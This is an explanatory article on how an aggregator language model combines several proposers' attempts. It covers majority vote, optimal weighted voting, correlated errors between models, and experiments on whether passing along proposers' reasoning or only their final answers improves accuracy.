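# What an aggregating model gains from other models' reasoning and from their final answers

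## How one model combines the answers of several

Large language models generate text by random sampling, so two runs of one model on the same mathematics problem can produce different answers. Developers use this variation by collecting several attempts at a question and combining them. They often do this with a fixed rule, usually choosing the most common answer. Alternatively, they can give the question and the attempts to another language model, called the aggregator, which writes the final answer. The models that supply the attempts are called proposers, and they can be different models or separate runs of the same one.

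Most proposers write out some reasoning and then a final answer, which is the short result that a grader checks, such as a number or an option letter. The system's builder has to choose what to pass to the aggregator. The reasoning can run to thousands of words, compared with a few characters for the final answer, and it is not at all obvious that reading it improves the aggregator's answer.

### One question on its way through

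Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, write the procedure as two sampling steps. For a question *x*, the proposer model draws *m* attempts independently of one another:

*yᵢ* ~ *p*_θ(*y* | *x*), for *i* = 1, …, *m*

The aggregator then draws its reply *ỹ* from a distribution that depends on the question and on all the attempts:

*ỹ* ~ *p*_φ(*y* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₘ*)

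Here θ and φ are the weights of the two models, and they may be identical. The second line describes a simple procedure in which a script pastes the attempts into a prompt below the question, and the aggregator answers from that text alone.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, split each attempt into a proposed answer (*X*) and its supporting reasoning (*Z*). An experimenter can give the aggregating model *X* alone (answers-only input), *Z* alone (reasoning-only input) or both (combined input).

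In an invented example, three proposers count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 4. One counts by first digit and gets the right answer, 10. The other two count every way to split 4 units among three digits, wrongly including those that start with 0, and get 15.

| Input condition | What the prompt contains after the question |
| --- | --- |
| Answers-only | Final answers from three attempts: 10, 15, 15 |
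| Reasoning-only | Attempt 1: "If the first digit is 4, one number works. If it is 3, two work; if 2, three; if 1, four. Add these up." Attempt 2: "To share 4 units among three digits, choose 2 places out of 6." Attempt 3: "Count the whole-number solutions of *a* + *b* + *c* = 4, allowing zeros." |
| Combined | The same three passages, each with its final answer attached: 10, 15 and 15 |

A majority vote returns 15 here, so this is a minority-correct question, meaning that some proposer is right but the most frequent answer is wrong. The aggregator can't detect the mistake from the answers "10, 15, 15" alone, but it can from the reasoning if it picks out the words "allowing zeros".

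Reasoning-only input is harder to produce than the table suggests. Anyone who reads attempt 1 can still work out the answer by adding 1, 2, 3 and 4. Real solutions also tend to mention the result before they state it as the final answer. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, masked the stated final answers of wrong attempts at 55 competition problems. The remaining text was free of earlier mentions of the answers for only 2 of those problems.

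The instructions given with the attempts also matter. Farmanfarmaian's combined prompt includes the instruction to "reuse correct reasoning, fix mistakes, and work out the correct solution yourself". The answers-only prompt lists the answers, separated by commas, with a warning that some may be wrong and an instruction to solve the problem. Both prompts call for a new attempt, but they differ in wording and length as well as in whether they include reasoning, so a gap in accuracy between them reflects all of these differences together.

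An aggregator's reply alone does not show how it reached its answer. If it replies "10", it may have adopted the first proposer's answer, which is selection, or it may have solved the problem itself and reached the same number. Synthesis means producing an answer that no proposer gave, and Zhao and colleagues have in mind an aggregator that detects mistakes, fills gaps or combines partial ideas from several attempts. But as Farmanfarmaian points out, an aggregator can also produce a correct answer that no proposer gave by ignoring the attempts and solving the problem afresh.

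### Private thinking, written solutions and summaries

In this literature, "reasoning" refers to three different kinds of text, and an aggregator that does well with one may do badly with another.

Many recent models generate long private thinking before they reply. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses *R* for this reasoning, which sits between a pair of markers, and *A* for the answer that follows. On the digit problem, a model might list 400, 310 and 301 in its private thinking, lose count, start again by first digit and check the sum twice. The text after the closing marker is usually a written solution that takes the reader through tidy steps to the final answer. Older models have no separate thinking stage, so their only reasoning is the steps they write in the reply. The third kind of text is a summary of the private thinking, which on the digit problem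 might be only "I counted by first digit".

Reasoning summaries vary a lot in what an aggregator can check in them. In an example on Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary shows every division. The example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* asks for the capital of France, and the summary is a paragraph mostly about tone, including that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm.

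The large AI companies withhold their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic does not return it under any setting. Its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty thinking field unless the developer requests a summary, which a different model writes. Asking Claude to copy its internal reasoning into the reply does not get around this, since several current models may refuse. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries on request, according to its guide for GPT-5.5. Google does the same for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, according to *Gemini thinking*.

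Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). One motive for summarizing is to stop rivals from training their own models on the full text (distillation). Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives that reason for a further restriction, on editing the conversation around the thinking.

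Models with downloadable weights are the exception. DeepSeek and Qwen return the chain of thought verbatim, according to Sean Goedecke's personal blog, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, reports full access for the company's open model gpt-oss. An outside researcher using commercial proposers can pass on their written solutions, and summaries where the developer offers them, but needs open models to pass on private thinking. That is probably one reason so much of the evidence comes from open models.

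### Earlier ways of combining answers

The simplest method discards the reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoning paths per question from one model, extracted the final answer *aᵢ* from each, and returned the most frequent one:

arg max over *a* of Σᵢ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*)

The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. This is majority vote, called "self-consistency" when all the votes come from one model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. It works because correct reasoning paths tend to agree more than mistaken ones do.

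Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and summaries. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that uses a model instead of a vote count. A script joins the full responses, eight by default, into one prompt, and the model is instructed to pick the response most consistent with the rest. The model therefore receives the reasoning along with the answers. With PaLM 2-L, the method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for an ordinary vote.

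Mixture-of-Agents also passes on full responses, but its aggregator writes a new one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) arranged six open models in layers, with each model reading everything the previous layer had written and a single aggregator at the end. The paper introduced the terms "proposer" and "aggregator". Its main result is a 65.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. That benchmark uses a GPT-4 judge to compare responses to open-ended requests, so the result is little evidence of whether an aggregator gets more final answers right. A recent successor, *ReM-MoA* (2026), passes on some of the best and some of the worst reasoning traces, each with a score and a rationale.

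In multi-agent debate, the models that propose answers also aggregate them. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, gave each copy the full responses of the other two, and asked for an updated response. After two rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 85%, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single copy, each with an error margin of about 4 points. A majority vote settled any disagreement left at the end. Voting remains the most common way to close a debate, with a share of 46.4% according to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026).

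The models in these early papers are long out of date, and their scores say little about current ones. The designs have lasted better.

### Scores and benchmarks

Two measures describe the proposers before any aggregation. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@*k* is the share of questions on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of *n* attempts at a question are correct, pass@1 for that question is *c*/*n*. Pass@*k* is the chance that a random set of *k* attempts contains a correct one:

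pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The digit problem has one correct attempt in three, so its pass@1 is one third and its pass@3 is 1, while the majority vote scores 0.

Pass@*k* is the upper limit on the score of an aggregator that only selects among the proposers' answers. It can't be used to answer questions, because picking out the correct attempt requires an answer key. Zhao and colleagues sampled attempts from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. Pass@1 was 35.7%, a majority vote over eight attempts scored 45.9%, and pass@8 was 61.4%. The 15.5-point gap between the vote and pass@8 comes from questions where at least one attempt was correct but the vote chose a wrong answer. Pass@*k* and pass@1 can also serve as training targets. *Reasoning over mathematical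 objects* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for pass@*k* on its proposals, which encourages variety, and for pass@1 on the aggregated answer.

Six benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 hard high-school competition problems in each year's set, with whole-number answers.
- HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, covers a broader range of mathematics, also in sets of 30 problems.
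- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, most of them easier than AIME's.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options each, in subjects from law to engineering.
- TruthfulQA poses 817 questions on which popular misconceptions invite a false answer.

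The three mathematics sets are reasoning-heavy because they mostly test whether a model can carry out many steps that depend on one another. TruthfulQA is knowledge-heavy because it mostly tests recall of facts. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro mix the two. The format can change from one study to the next, and Zhang and colleagues run even AIME as multiple choice. Each problem in a 30-problem set is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is why Zhao and colleagues drew 128 attempts per problem and averaged over 16 groups of eight.

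### The scores an aggregator has to beat

The first comparison is with the aggregator model answering the question without seeing the proposers' attempts. Farmanfarmaian runs this "fresh solve" with the same sampling settings and output length limit as the aggregation. Without this comparison, the proposers get credit for problems the aggregator could have solved alone. It matters most when every proposer is wrong, because a correct reply then looks like synthesis but may just be another try.

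The second baseline is the best proposer alone. If one proposer is much stronger than the rest, an aggregator can score well by copying it, without adding anything. The experimenter should identify the best proposer on separate questions, because the top score on the test questions may partly reflect luck. When one model makes all the attempts and also aggregates them, the first two baselines are the same.

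Majority vote is the third, and it needs no further model calls once the attempts exist. Its strength depends partly on how answers are counted. Farmanfarmaian's rule compares answers as strings of characters, so "1/2" and "0.5" would split a vote. More elaborate methods may do little better than a plain count. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which converts reasoning traces into graphs of steps and merges them, reports 69.9% for its method against 68.9% for the vote. With a smaller model extracting the graphs, its method's figure fell to 68.3%.

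An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the apparent gain from aggregation can depend on the baseline. They had Qwen3-1.7B, with no special training, aggregate eight attempts by the larger Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. It scored 76.7%, which is 41 points more than it managed alone and 7 points more than a single attempt by the larger model. A majority vote over the same attempts scored 78.7%. On the 2024 HMMT problems, the aggregator beat the vote, 48.6% to 44.6%.

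## What answers and reasoning can each tell the aggregator

Probability theory shows, without any experiments, how much an aggregator could learn from final answers and from reasoning. Zhang and colleagues write the output of proposer *i* as a pair (*Xᵢ*, *Zᵢ*), where *Xᵢ* is its final answer and *Zᵢ* is the supporting text.

### The best way to weigh votes

A majority vote counts every proposer equally. If the builder knows that some proposers are more accurate than others, a weighted vote does better, and under simple assumptions an exact formula gives the weights.

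Suppose a question has *K* options, each equally likely to be right before anyone answers. Proposer *i* picks the right one with probability *pᵢ*, and otherwise picks one of the *K* − 1 wrong ones at random. Suppose also that proposers err independently, so that for a given right answer, one proposer's choice gives no clue to another's. If option *s* is right, the probability of seeing the answers that came in is a product with one factor per proposer: *pᵢ* for each proposer who chose *s*, and (1 − *pᵢ*)/(*K* − 1) for each who did not. Dividing by the product of (1 − *pᵢ*)/(*K* − 1) over all proposers, which is the same whichever option is right, leaves only the factors of those who chose *s*:

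∏ (*K* − 1)*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*), over all *i* with *Xᵢ* = *s*

The best guess is the option with the largest product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the best rule is a vote in which proposer *i* has the weight

*wᵢ* = ln[(*K* − 1)*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)]

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call this rule Optimal Weight and prove that no other way of using the same answers and accuracies is right more often. With two options, a proposer's weight reduces to the log-odds ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which Zhang and colleagues trace to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). A proposer at chance level, *p* = 1/*K*, gets a weight of zero.

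The number of options matters a great deal. Take one proposer who is right 90% of the time and disagrees with several who are right 60% of the time and agree with each other:

| Options | Weight at 90% | Weight at 60% | Agreeing 60% proposers that the 90% proposer outweighs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 2.60 | 1 |

Agreement between proposers is stronger evidence that they are right when there are more possible answers. Two wrong proposers always agree when there are two options, but only one time in nine when there are ten. When the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the two weights are 9.1 and 7.3, so a plain count of votes comes close to the best rule. This is one reason majority vote is a strong baseline on competition mathematics.

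If all proposers are equally accurate, all the weights are equal and majority vote is the best rule. This is usually the case with repeated samples from one model. The split of the vote also shows how narrowly the model prefers its top answer, because random sampling produces other answers too. If the model always gave its preferred answer, this information would be lost. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong) shows that groups of somewhat random experts can outperform perfectly rational ones for this reason.

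When proposers differ in accuracy, the weighted vote is more accurate than any one of them unless one proposer's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. In the four-option case, if one proposer is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate, the vote always matches the 90% proposer's answer, so the panel is no more accurate than that proposer alone. Adding a third 60% proposer makes the panel more accurate, because the three can outvote the 90% proposer when they agree.

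A prompt that contains only answers often leaves out information the formula needs. For example, the list "10, 15, 15" doesn't show which answer came from the strong proposer. Even an ideal aggregator could then do no better than choose the most common answer, unless it could solve the problem itself.

### When proposers share their mistakes

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the proposers err independently. Suppose five proposers, each right 60% of the time, answer a question with four options, and three say B and two say C. Each vote multiplies the odds for its option by 4.5, so B leads by 4.5³ to 4.5², or 4.5 to 1. Now suppose the three who said B always agree with one another, whether right or wrong. The list of answers is the same, but those three now count as one proposer, so C leads by 4.5 to 1.

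Language models are somewhere between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were random. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. The effect can be stronger in a specialist field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

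Individual accuracies leave the amount of overlap wide open. For two models judging false claims, with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of questions. This can rise to 5% if the weaker model also gets wrong every question that the better model gets wrong.

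Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation φ, they carry about as much information as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)φ] independent voters. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, and measured φ = 0.39. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation no panel, however large, would exceed 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Weighting the votes by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the weights came from the answer key. Some of the models' errors may not be errors, because the key was the majority view of 100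 people who often disagreed with each other.

Adding voters can't cure this. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, model each error as the result of a hidden difficulty variable that the models partly share. For true-or-false questions, models of accuracy α, and a correlation ρ between the hidden variables, the error rate of the best possible rule falls only to

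Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows without limit, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, an infinite panel is still wrong about 12% of the time.

Real panels may do worse than such a model predicts. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 language models on 330 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, though that is only 17 of them. A model of the same kind, fitted to the correlation between every pair, predicted 2.3%. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent. The number of wrong models on each question could always be even, in which case all three never fail together, or always odd, in which case all three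 fail on a quarter of the questions.

Joint failures are what keep pass@*k*, the ceiling for any rule that picks one of the proposers' answers, below 100%.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Measuring accuracies takes an answer key, but anyone can measure how often two models agree. Ai and colleagues use this agreement in two ways.

The first is to estimate the accuracies and put them into the Optimal Weight formula. Under the assumptions above, proposers *i* and *j* agree with probability

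*pᵢpⱼ* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *pⱼ*)/(*K* − 1)

where the first term covers the cases in which both are right and the second those in which they share a wrong answer by chance. With four options, a 90% proposer and a 60% proposer agree on 55% of questions, and two 60% proposers agree on 41%. Given the agreement rates of three or more models, a program can search for the accuracies that fit them best.

The second is a new voting rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP). Its ancestor, the "surprisingly popular" method, was designed for human crowds and picks the answer that gets more votes than the crowd's own members would predict. ISP changes how it makes the prediction. It scores each option *s* as

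Σᵢ 1(*Xᵢ* = *s*) − Σᵢ *S*(*s*, *i*)

The first sum is the number of votes for *s*. *S*(*s*, *i*) is the expected vote of model *i* for *s* if the other models had answered differently. To compute it, ISP takes each other model *j* and each answer *a* that *j* did not give, looks up how often *i* answers *s* when *j* answers *a*, and averages the results.

With two options, ISP reduces to a vote in which each model's weight is proportional to its average rate of agreement with the others. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two proposers are always right and two guess at random. Majority vote is right 7/8 of the time, because a quarter of the questions end in a tie that is settled by a coin toss. ISP is always right, because the reliable proposers have an average agreement of 2/3 and outweigh the guessers, who have 1/2, in every tie. With more options, the weights become more equal and ISP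 approaches an unweighted vote.

Ai and colleagues tested both methods on four models from different families, including GPT-4o and Phi-4. The tasks were predicting which of two responses people would prefer (UltraFeedback), answering four-option knowledge questions (MMLU), and predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health program in India (ARMMAN).

| Accuracy | Majority vote | ISP | Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies | Best single model |
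| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a plain vote are small, and the best single model still scored higher on MMLU. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority vote scored 17.2%, ISP 18.7% and Optimal Weight 24.8%.

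Agreement is an unreliable measure of accuracy because models that share mistakes also agree. Gorbett and colleagues point out that estimates of accuracy from agreement usually assume independent errors and break down when models err together. If the two 60% proposers in the earlier example always gave identical answers, they would agree with each other 100% of the time and still agree with the 90% proposer 55% of the time. The accuracies that fit these rates exactly are 100% for each weak proposer and 55% for the strong one, which reverses their true ranking. Similarly, if the two guessers in the ISP example copied each other, their average agreement would rise to 2/3 and ISP could no longer break the tie.

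Ai and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption by allowing some questions to be harder for every model, and their results still hold. But in that extension, the right answer is still each model's most likely choice, however hard the question is. This excludes questions with a wrong option that most models prefer, and minority-correct questions are often of this kind.

### What the reasoning adds

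In the digit problem from the previous section, the two proposers that answered 15 made the same mistake of letting the first digit be zero. An aggregator can find this shared mistake if it has their reasoning, but from the answers alone, the two votes look like separate confirmations.

Reasoning can be useful even when every final answer is wrong. Suppose the first proposer had added 1, 2, 3 and 4 and got 11. Any rule that picks from the answers 11, 15 and 15 would fail, and nothing in them indicates the right answer. The first proposer's reasoning still contains the correct count for each first digit, so an aggregator that redid the sum would get 10. A trace may also supply a fact the aggregator lacks, such as a theorem or the boiling point of a compound, though the aggregator then has to assess whether it is correct.

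The value of finding faults can be calculated. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best vote when a second model has scored each piece of reasoning. Their scorer is a process reward model, which developers train to grade reasoning step by step, but the same formula applies to an aggregator that passes a verdict *vᵢ* on each trace. The weight of proposer *i* becomes

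*wᵢ* = ln[(*K* − 1)*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)] + ln[P(*vᵢ* | right) / P(*vᵢ* | wrong)]

The first term is the earlier vote weight. The second compares how often the aggregator gives that verdict to traces with right answers and to traces with wrong answers.

In the earlier example, five proposers with 60% accuracy split three for B and two for C, and their answers alone favor B by 4.5 to 1. Suppose the aggregator also reads the reasoning and finds faults in all three B traces and in neither C trace. How much this should count against B depends on how good the aggregator is at finding faults.

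| How often the aggregator flags a trace | Factor for each B trace | Factor for each C trace | Better-supported answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only, no reading | 4.5 | 4.5 | B, by 4.5 to 1 |
| 70% of wrong traces, 20% of right ones | 4.5 × 0.2/0.7 = 1.29 | 4.5 × 0.8/0.3 = 12 | C, by about 68 to 1 |
| 50% of wrong traces, 40% of right ones | 4.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 3.6 | 4.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 5.4 | B, by 1.6 to 1 |

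The overall odds are the product of three B factors and two C factors. A competent reader should confidently overrule the majority, while a poor reader who sees the same pattern of faults should stay with it. Both should still use the vote count.

In the middle row, a flagged trace still counts slightly in favor of its answer, since 1.29 is more than 1. If the aggregator flagged only 10% of right traces, the factor would fall to 0.64, and each extra flagged trace for B would make B less likely. Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights for badly scored solutions to MATH problems were consistently negative across pairs of small generating models and scorers, so each one counted against its answer. They looked for a better rule because, in earlier benchmark results, a majority vote sometimes beat the common method of taking the single best-scored solution, which ignores how many attempts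 agree.

These odds assume that the proposers' answers are independent of one another, conditional on the right answer, and that the proposers spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. They also assume that the aggregator's verdict on one trace does not depend on the other traces, and that its probability of flagging a trace depends only on whether the trace is right or wrong.

The assumption about verdicts is probably the weakest. If three B traces contain the same subtle mistake, an aggregator that misses it once will probably miss it three times. In the extreme case, where the aggregator always gives the same verdict to traces that reach the same answer, the three flags on B count as one flag, and the two clean verdicts on C count as one clean verdict. With flagging rates of 70% and 20%, C's lead then shrinks from about 68:1 to about 2:1.

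An aggregator may also share the proposers' blind spots. Kim and colleagues graded models on the same leaderboard using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated the models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it also made. This suggests that an aggregator is least likely to catch the mistakes it shares with the proposers. However, the judges only compared answers, so the result doesn't show whether reading the reasoning would have exposed those mistakes.

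### Why more text can hurt a real reader

In theory, adding reasoning to the answers can't lower accuracy. An ideal reader picks the most probable answer given everything in front of it, and its expected accuracy satisfies

E[max P(*y* | *X*, *Z*)] ≥ E[max P(*y* | *X*)]

where each maximum is over the possible answers *y*. The reader with both inputs can always give the answer it would have given from *X* alone, and it departs from that answer only when the text makes another one more probable. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions. On any single question, a persuasive but mistaken trace can mislead even an ideal reader.

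The guarantee also requires the aggregator to weigh its judgments of the traces by their actual accuracy. Suppose it flags 50% of wrong traces and 40% of right ones but behaves as if those rates were 70% and 20%. Given three flagged traces for B and two unflagged traces for C, it switches from B to C. On such questions, B is right about 60% of the time and C about 37%. The aggregator would have done better without the reasoning, even though the reasoning contained some information.

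Language models also depart from the ideal in simpler ways. Zhang and colleagues found that one aggregator scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher when the prompt listed the more accurate proposers last rather than first, without stating their accuracies. This order should make no difference to an ideal reader. Adding a weak proposer sometimes lowered an aggregator's accuracy, whereas an ideal reader would have ignored it. Several experiments have directly measured harm from peers' text.

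### Two useless answers that become decisive

So far, an answer's value has depended only on the accuracy of the proposer that gave it. It can also depend on the information the aggregator already has, as Zhang and colleagues prove by constructing an extreme case.

The questions are true-or-false, coded as 1 and 0. The aggregator has a hunch *H* of its own, and there are four proposers, of whom it can consult two. *H* and the first proposer's answer *X*₁ are independent coin flips. The second proposer gives the same answer as the first 90% of the time. The right answer is

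*Y* = *H* ⊕ *X*₁ ⊕ *X*₂

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The third and fourth proposers are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other.

An aggregator can be right every time by keeping its hunch when the first two proposers agree and reversing it when they differ. *X*₁ ⊕ *X*₂ is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, so by the formula the hunch is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The two proposers look redundant because they nearly always agree, and their answers are worthless on their own. Each is right half the time, and even together they give no information about *Y* to someone who doesn't know *H*.

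The third and fourth proposers give the aggregator lower accuracy than the first two. Zhang and colleagues put it at 80% because they assume the hunch alone gives the aggregator no information. This is a mistake, since the first two proposers agree 90% of the time and the hunch alone is therefore right 90% of the time. An aggregator that follows the hunch unless both the third and fourth proposers disagree with it reaches about 93%. Their main conclusion still holds, because only the first pair gives 100%.

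The usual ways of choosing proposers all pick the third and fourth here, which is the wrong pair. These two are more accurate than the first two, disagree with each other more often, and give answers that carry more information about *Y*. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is optimal when errors are independent. That rule fails here because the first two proposers' errors depend on each other and on the hunch.

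No real question set looks like this, and Zhang and colleagues call the construction artificial. In a milder version, two similar models could usually agree, with their rare disagreements marking trick questions on which the aggregator's initial judgment tends to be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the proposer that helped an aggregator most was sometimes a weak one.

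## Experiments that change what the aggregator is shown

Seeing the proposers' reasoning helps an aggregator that judges reasoning well but can hurt one that judges it badly. An experimenter can test which is true of a language model by giving it the same saved attempts each time and varying how much of each attempt the prompt includes.

### One peer's answer, with and without its reasoning

In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this design on four benchmarks that range from medical knowledge to arithmetic. Three runs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered each question. Li and colleagues then took the runs two at a time and asked one, the receiver, to reconsider its solution after a message from the other, the sender. The message was either the sender's final answer alone or its full written solution, including the answer. In a control condition, the receiver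 tried again without a message. A script removed the private thinking before passing anything on, so the only reasoning the receiver saw from the sender was in the written solution.

The receiver in effect aggregates two proposals, one of them its own. The cases that matter most are those where exactly one of the two proposals is right, because a vote would tie. Li and colleagues report two rates for these split pairs. The correction rate is how often an initially wrong receiver ends up right when the sender was right. The preservation rate is how often an initially right receiver stays right when the sender was wrong. Each split pair is counted twice, once with each side as the receiver, so the average of the two rates is the accuracy on these pairs. A receiver that never changes its answer scores 50%, and so does one that always copies the sender.

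| Benchmark | Message | Correction | Preservation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| | Answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| | Full solution | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | None | 8.2% | 92.9% | 50.5% |
| | Answer only | 38.8% | 63.3% | 51.0% |
| | Full solution | 80.6% | 34.7% | 57.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | None | 14.0% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
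| | Answer only | 56.1% | 63.2% | 59.6% |
| | Full solution | 74.6% | 47.4% | 61.0% |
| GSM8K | None | 13.0% | 92.4% | 52.7% |
| | Answer only | 39.1% | 70.7% | 54.9% |
| | Full solution | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

Seeing the sender's reasoning made the receiver easier to persuade, whether or not the sender was right. On MedQA, receivers that saw only an answer switched to it 39% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. With the full solution, those rates rose to 80% and 58%. The ratio between these rates fell from about 2.0 to 1.4, so a switch after reading the full solution is weaker evidence that the new answer is right than a switch after seeing only the answer.

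On balance, the reasoning added 1.7 points on MedQA, 6.6 on ARC-Challenge and 1.3 on GPQA Diamond, and subtracted 3.3 points on GSM8K. All four 95% intervals include zero. Each rate comes from only 92 to 116 cases, so the true effect could be a gain or a loss of several points. The loss on GSM8K is surprising, since arithmetic steps should be easier to check than medical claims. But Qwen3-4B already gets 94.6% of GSM8K right on its first try, and the few problems on which its runs disagree may be unusual.

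Sending only the final answer has a moderate effect on both the correction and preservation rates, and a much cruder policy could have a similar effect. If the system sent the full solution on a random third of the MedQA pairs and nothing on the rest, it would roughly match the preservation rate of answer-only messages, with a correction rate of about 31% against their 38.8%. The difference is within the margin of error, as it is on the other three benchmarks.

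Li and colleagues repeated the test with the larger Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks. On split pairs, receivers shown full solutions scored higher than those shown bare answers on MedQA (62.0% to 58.7%) and lower on GPQA Diamond (57.4% to 58.3%). Over all questions, including those on which the runs agreed, the estimated accuracies were almost the same, at 80.1% and 79.8% on MedQA and 59.3% and 59.4% on GPQA Diamond. Receivers with no message scored 78.9% on MedQA and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond.

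The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the reasoning. Under the default prompt, the receiver had to assess its own reasoning and the message critically. Under a stricter prompt, it had to check the sender's claims against the problem, then check its own reasoning, and decide using only the claims that passed these checks. On GPQA Diamond, full solutions under the stricter prompt gave 55.3% correction and 61.4% preservation, very close to the figures for bare answers under the default prompt.

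Qwen3-4B hardly ever reached the right answer when both initial attempts were wrong. Depending on the benchmark, the receiver did so in 0.3% to 1.4% of cases with the peer's full solution and in 1.5% to 2.5% of cases with no message.

The no-message control is important because almost any change to a prompt alters some answers. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) tests this with two changes that carry no information about the question. One moves each answer option down a position, and the other replaces the helper model's message with its message about a different question. The test counts how many more questions the system would get right if an answer key picked the better of the altered and unaltered runs. The two irrelevant changes produced about as many of these potential gains as real messages did. Answers that change from wrong to right after a message are therefore poor evidence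 that the message's content helped.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the answer

Li and colleagues did not test reasoning-only input. Farmanfarmaian came closer, using 220 sets of wrong attempts at the 55 competition problems mentioned earlier. A script moved each attempt's final answer out of the text into a separate field. The field contained the original wrong value, a mask or a different wrong value, while the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

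Accuracy was 0.5 points lower when the answers were masked, with a 95% interval from 5.0 points lower to 3.6 points higher. When the answer field showed a planted value instead of the original answer, the aggregator gave that value 6.8 points more often. The answer field thus had some influence on the aggregator's answers, but hiding a wrong answer there didn't help the aggregator find the right one.

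Most of the masked attempts still mentioned their answer earlier in the text, so the test only partly isolated the reasoning from the answers. Every attempt was also wrong, so the test can't measure how much an aggregator would lose if a correct answer were masked.

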